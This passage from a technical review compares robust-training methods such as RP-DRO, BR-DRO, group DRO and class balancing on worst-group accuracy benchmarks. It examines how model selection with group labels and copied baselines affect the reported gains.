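RP-DRO lowers average accuracy by 8.5 points on BiasedSST, 4.9 on FDCL18 and 2.8 on CelebA. Group DRO lowers it more on all three (17.2, 9.1 and 3.3 points). Some loss is hard to avoid on BiasedSST because a model that ignores the token "so," has to infer the sentiment of every review from the rest of the text.

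Average accuracy on Waterbirds does not fall in Michel and colleagues' results, probably because of how they computed it. They report plain accuracy on the test set, whose backgrounds are balanced, so a method that helps the rare groups also raises the average. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* reports an ERM average of 97.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 89.2% in Michel and colleagues' results. The higher figure is about what one gets by weighting the groups by their training shares.

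### BR-DRO and class balancing

The main comparison in *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* includes a simple method from Idrissi and colleagues that gives each class the same total weight and needs neither group labels nor an adversary. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. The standard errors for worst-group accuracy over five runs are between 0.3 and 1.1 points.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
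|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.0 (97.1) | 46.9 (95.4) | 57.2 (92.3) |
| CVaR | 75.5 (96.3) | 64.7 (82.2) | 60.2 (92.3) |
| *Learning from Failure* | 77.6 (90.7) | 77.4 (85.3) | 58.9 (92.4) |
| Class balancing | 85.8 (93.7) | 80.4 (84.9) | 67.7 (91.7) |
| *Just Train Twice* | 86.6 (93.2) | 81.3 (87.6) | 69.4 (90.8) |
| BR-DRO, bottleneck | 86.3 (94.1) | 80.9 (86.7) | 68.7 (90.5) |
| BR-DRO, linear | 86.4 (93.8) | 80.4 (87.7) | 68.9 (91.0) |
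| Group DRO | 91.1 (93.2) | 88.4 (92.3) | 70.0 (88.5) |

BR-DRO beats CVaR by 8 to 16 points, which is strong evidence that restricting the adversary helps. But class balancing comes within about a point of BR-DRO on every dataset, so weights that depend only on the label achieve nearly the same result. On CelebA, about 15% of the training images show blond hair, so balancing the classes gives each of these images, including those of blond men, about 3.4 times its ordinary weight. Similarly, much of ARL's gain on Adult appeared only when the adversary saw the label.

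The standard errors understate the uncertainty in the smallest differences in the table. They measure variation between training runs, but every run uses the same test images. CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men, so one image changes accuracy on that group by 0.56 points. The difference between *Just Train Twice* and the bottleneck version of BR-DRO on CelebA is 0.4 points, which is less than the effect of one image.

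An appendix adds two methods that cluster the network's features and use the clusters as groups. Sohoni and colleagues' method reached 77.3% on Waterbirds and 64.9% on CelebA. Seo and colleagues' later method, which takes each cluster's size into account, reached 85.2% and 81.7%. So clustering can do about as well as the limited adversary.

Group DRO leads by about 5 points on Waterbirds and 7 on CelebA, but by only about 1 on CivilComments. On CelebA it also has the highest average accuracy of the robust methods in the main table. The other methods must raise the weight of many images outside the rare group in order to raise the weight of those inside it, which lowers their average accuracy by 8 to 13 points.

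### Groups outside the training list

These scores all depend on who defined the groups. The BR-DRO paper therefore divides the CivilComments test data more finely. Each of the usual 16 groups combines one of eight identities, such as "female" or "Muslim", with whether the comment is toxic. The paper adds groups for every pair of identities, for 72 in total, and computes the lowest accuracy over all of them.

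Group DRO had trained on only 16 of the 72 groups, and its worst-group accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.0% when all 72 were tested. The two versions of BR-DRO scored 62.9% and 62.5%, class balancing 61.9%, *Just Train Twice* 60.5%, CVaR 56.5% and ERM 52.8%. Part of the fall is unavoidable, because the lowest of the 72 scores can't be higher than the lowest of the original 16. But group DRO's small lead also shrinks to 0.1 points when the test includes groups it did not train on. This is a mild form of the gerrymandering problem, and the learned adversary does about as well on it as class balancing.

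Someone who chooses groups by the gaps between them can also choose the wrong ones. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), models learned to rely on a shortcut attribute, and their AUC fell by 0.10 to 0.25 on test data where the shortcut no longer predicted the label. Their accuracy also differed sharply between groups defined by another attribute. A researcher who noticed only that difference might train and evaluate the models on those groups, even though the shortcut was a different attribute.

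The BR-DRO paper also tests all the methods on two datasets without predefined group shifts. In FMoW, the task is to classify land use in satellite images. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from after 2013. In Camelyon17, the task is to find tumours in tissue slides from hospitals not in the training data.

On FMoW, ERM had the highest average accuracy (53.3%) and worst-region accuracy (32.4%). The linear version of BR-DRO came closest, with 53.1% and 32.3%, while group DRO reached 51.9% and 30.4%. On Camelyon17, ERM scored 70.6% and the linear BR-DRO 71.2%, a difference well within the standard errors. The other methods did no better than ERM, and some were 4 to 5 points worse. BR-DRO did avoid most of the accuracy loss seen with CVaR. Reweighting should help little on Camelyon17, because no weights on the training slides can reproduce the appearance of slides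 from a new hospital.

### What choosing with group labels is worth

BR-DRO's developers chose its settings for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments by worst-group accuracy on group-labelled validation data, but took the competing methods' settings from earlier papers. They also chose settings for several methods with fewer group labels. They used average validation accuracy when no labels were available, and a weighted mean of average accuracy and worst-group accuracy on the labelled part when there were a few. The table shows worst-group accuracy by the share of labels available.

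| Method | Waterbirds, none | 2% | 10% | CelebA, none | 2% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 63.9 | 65.8 | 74.1 | 33.6 | 40.4 | 63.2 |
| *Learning from Failure* | 48.6 | 58.9 | 79.5 | 34.0 | 58.9 | 78.3 |
| *Just Train Twice* | 62.7 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 42.1 | 68.3 | 80.3 |
| BR-DRO, bottleneck | 69.3 | 77.6 | 84.9 | 52.4 | 71.2 | 79.9 |
| BR-DRO, linear | 68.9 | 75.2 | 86.1 | 55.8 | 63.5 | 80.4 |

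Without group labels, *Just Train Twice* falls to about half its usual worst-group accuracy on CelebA. With 2% of the labels, it recovers 26 points, far more than the difference between any two of the better methods in the main comparison. The best-known results for these methods rely on some group labels, although people often describe the methods as working without them.

The same experiment provides the best evidence for BR-DRO on clean data. Without any group labels, BR-DRO beats *Just Train Twice* by at least 6 points on Waterbirds and 10 on CelebA. With 10% of the labels, the two methods are within 2 points. The table gives no standard errors, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but BR-DRO is ahead on both datasets and with both kinds of adversary.

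### Why the two sets of results do not combine

On CelebA, RP-DRO's main result is 55.8% and BR-DRO's is 80.9%. This difference is almost no evidence about the adversaries, because Michel and colleagues selected RP-DRO without group labels, whereas BR-DRO's 80.9% relied on them for selection. The two methods look very similar when both are selected without group labels. BR-DRO then scored 52.4% or 55.8% on CelebA, against 55.8% for RP-DRO, and about 69% on Waterbirds, against 73.5%.

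The results for CVaR support this explanation. Michel and colleagues found it worse than ERM on CelebA, while the BR-DRO paper reported it as 18 points better. But when models were selected without labels, CVaR scored 36.0% in one paper and 33.6% in the other, so the disagreement comes mainly from how each paper selected models.

Even the comparison without labels is not quite equal. Michel and colleagues chose RP-DRO models with their Minmax rule, while the BR-DRO paper used average accuracy, which tends to favour models that use the shortcut. The BR-DRO paper also reports strong regularisation and early stopping in training. Michel and colleagues also chose among checkpoints, but they list no penalty on the parameters among their training settings. Group DRO, which had full group labels in both papers, reached 85.6% on Waterbirds in one and 91.1% in the other. This 5.5-point difference,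 for the same method on the same data, is larger than most of the differences between methods that people would like to interpret.

*Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems* (2026) shows how much the strength of the L2 penalty can affect group DRO. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 42.0% on CelebA and 76.5% on Waterbirds with a weak penalty, and 85.4% and 84.2% with a strong one. These figures are very close to those of Sagawa and colleagues. The paper's own method reached 86.1% and 83.6% with the weak penalty, so it depends much less on the penalty's strength, though its average accuracy was about 4 points lower on CelebA and 7 points lower on Waterbirds.

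RP-DRO is 33 points behind group DRO on CelebA, but Michel and colleagues did not report its CelebA result with a checkpoint chosen using group labels. BR-DRO gained about 25 to 28 points when its checkpoint was chosen that way. If RP-DRO gained as much, most of its deficit would come from model selection and not from its adversary.

### Labelled validation data for P-DRO

Michel and colleagues ran this kind of test for P-DRO in 2021. They used FDCL18 and a second dataset, DWMW17, which has 25,000 tweets labelled as hate speech (6%), offensive (76%) or neither (18%). Combining these labels with the four varieties of English gives 12 groups. The table shows worst-group accuracy when they chose the stopping point and settings with and without group labels on the validation data.

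| Method | FDCL18, without | FDCL18, with | DWMW17, without | DWMW17, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 19.6 | 34.1 | 53.2 | 53.2 |
| Worst mixture of topics | 16.5 | 34.8 | 45.3 | 52.0 |
| Free weights, KL | 17.5 | 43.1 | 54.1 | 49.4 |
| P-DRO | 30.3 | 47.6 | 69.1 | 63.1 |

On FDCL18, using labels to choose the model improved ERM by 14.5 points without any change to the training objective, more than the 10.7 points by which P-DRO beat ERM without labels. The labels helped the free weights most, and P-DRO's lead over them shrank from 12.7 points to 4.5 points, which is about 1.2 standard errors. So a good part of P-DRO's advantage on this dataset came from selecting better models when labels were absent.

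RP-DRO's result on FDCL18 holds despite this objection. RP-DRO scored 53.5% without any group labels, which is higher than every FDCL18 score in the table, including those of methods that had labelled validation data. This is probably the strongest single result for a learned adversary on these benchmarks.

Two results on DWMW17 are odd. P-DRO did 6 points worse when Michel and colleagues chose the model using the true groups than when they chose without them. Some groups are very small, so a score based on a few validation tweets can lead to a poor choice by chance. ERM's average accuracy was only 69.4%, although a classifier that always answered "offensive" would score about 76% if the test tweets had the same mix as the full dataset. Either the mix is different or the 69.4% is not an ordinary average. When models are chosen without group labels, P-DRO's 16-point lead over ERM is large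 compared with the spread over runs, but these oddities are a reason not to rely on it too much.

### Two scores for ERM on BiasedSST

RP-DRO's gain over ERM on BiasedSST depends on which ERM score one uses. Michel and colleagues report 2.2% for ERM in their main results but 33.0% in their batch-size experiment, and they don't explain the difference. RP-DRO scored 44.2% in that experiment with the same batch size of 64, so its gain there is 11 points, compared with 48 in the main results. Free weights with a KL bound scored 28.1% in the main results, which would be worse than ERM's 33.0%.

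The two ERM results may differ because the checkpoints were chosen by different rules. The better ERM model has a lower average accuracy, 92.4% compared with 95.1%, and ERM on FDCL18 changed in the same direction when group labels were used to choose the checkpoint. The training settings may also have changed between papers. The main text results for ERM, KL weights, P-DRO and group DRO match those of 2021 to the last digit, so Michel and colleagues evidently reused them, while the batch-size experiment was new. RP-DRO beats ERM either way, but the 48-point gap may greatly overstate what its adversary adds.

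### Comparisons by other researchers

These doubts matter more because other researchers have not repeated the experiments. Delzer and Bender point out that papers introducing a method usually test it against a few competitors, and that each paper uses its own datasets and training procedure. They add that ERM has sometimes performed as well as the specialised methods in independent benchmarks.

Many recent papers don't rerun the older methods. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) takes all its group DRO results from earlier papers. *ProME* (2026) describes its table as "reported rather than controlled comparisons". In *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), group DRO has worst-group accuracies of 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI, the same figures that Sagawa and colleagues published in 2019.

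Copying results can also introduce errors. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists group DRO at 77.7% on CivilComments and 69.9% on MultiNLI. The two figures seem to be swapped, since 77.7% is the original result for MultiNLI. A reader would conclude that group DRO is more than 8 points ahead of *Just Train Twice* on CivilComments, when the real difference is less than one point.

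Some papers train several methods under one protocol. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) reruns methods from SubpopBench, an earlier benchmark, on top of the same ERM network. It also includes an ERM network trained with a stronger recipe. The stronger recipe alone raised worst-group accuracy by 5 to 34 points on six of nine datasets and lowered it by about 2 points on two. A new method that starts from a better network can therefore score much higher than its competitors even if the method itself is no better.

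*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) covers seven datasets with five runs per method. Well-tuned ERM matched or beat methods designed for fairness, and none of those methods was best everywhere. Random changes to the training images, a standard technique with no fairness objective, improved both fairness and accuracy on several datasets. The conditions were still not fully equal, because the benchmark selects the ERM model by a different rule from the one it uses for the other methods.

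Delzer and Bender used the same small, biased datasets for all their methods and kept the bias in the validation data, which made model selection unreliable. Methods that use explanations of the network's decisions generally did better than group DRO and deep feature reweighting. The most consistent was *counterfactual knowledge distillation*, which, unlike reweighting, adds new training examples by altering existing images so that the shortcut no longer matches the label.

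None of these comparisons includes a learned adversary, including those in Delzer and Bender and in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) compares its method with nine others, including group DRO and *Just Train Twice*, but none of them uses a parametric adversary. On its altered datasets, it runs only methods that use known groups, which makes the comparison fairer but excludes RP-DRO and BR-DRO.

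Shen and colleagues ran the nearest thing to an independent test. It included AGRO, whose second model redraws the groups to raise the classifier's loss. They gave the competing methods the same group-labelled validation images, one part for predicting groups and another for tuning. Their own bilevel method outperformed every competitor, including AGRO. But the result is weak evidence of how RP-DRO or BR-DRO would do, because AGRO's second model assigns examples to groups instead of weighting them directly.
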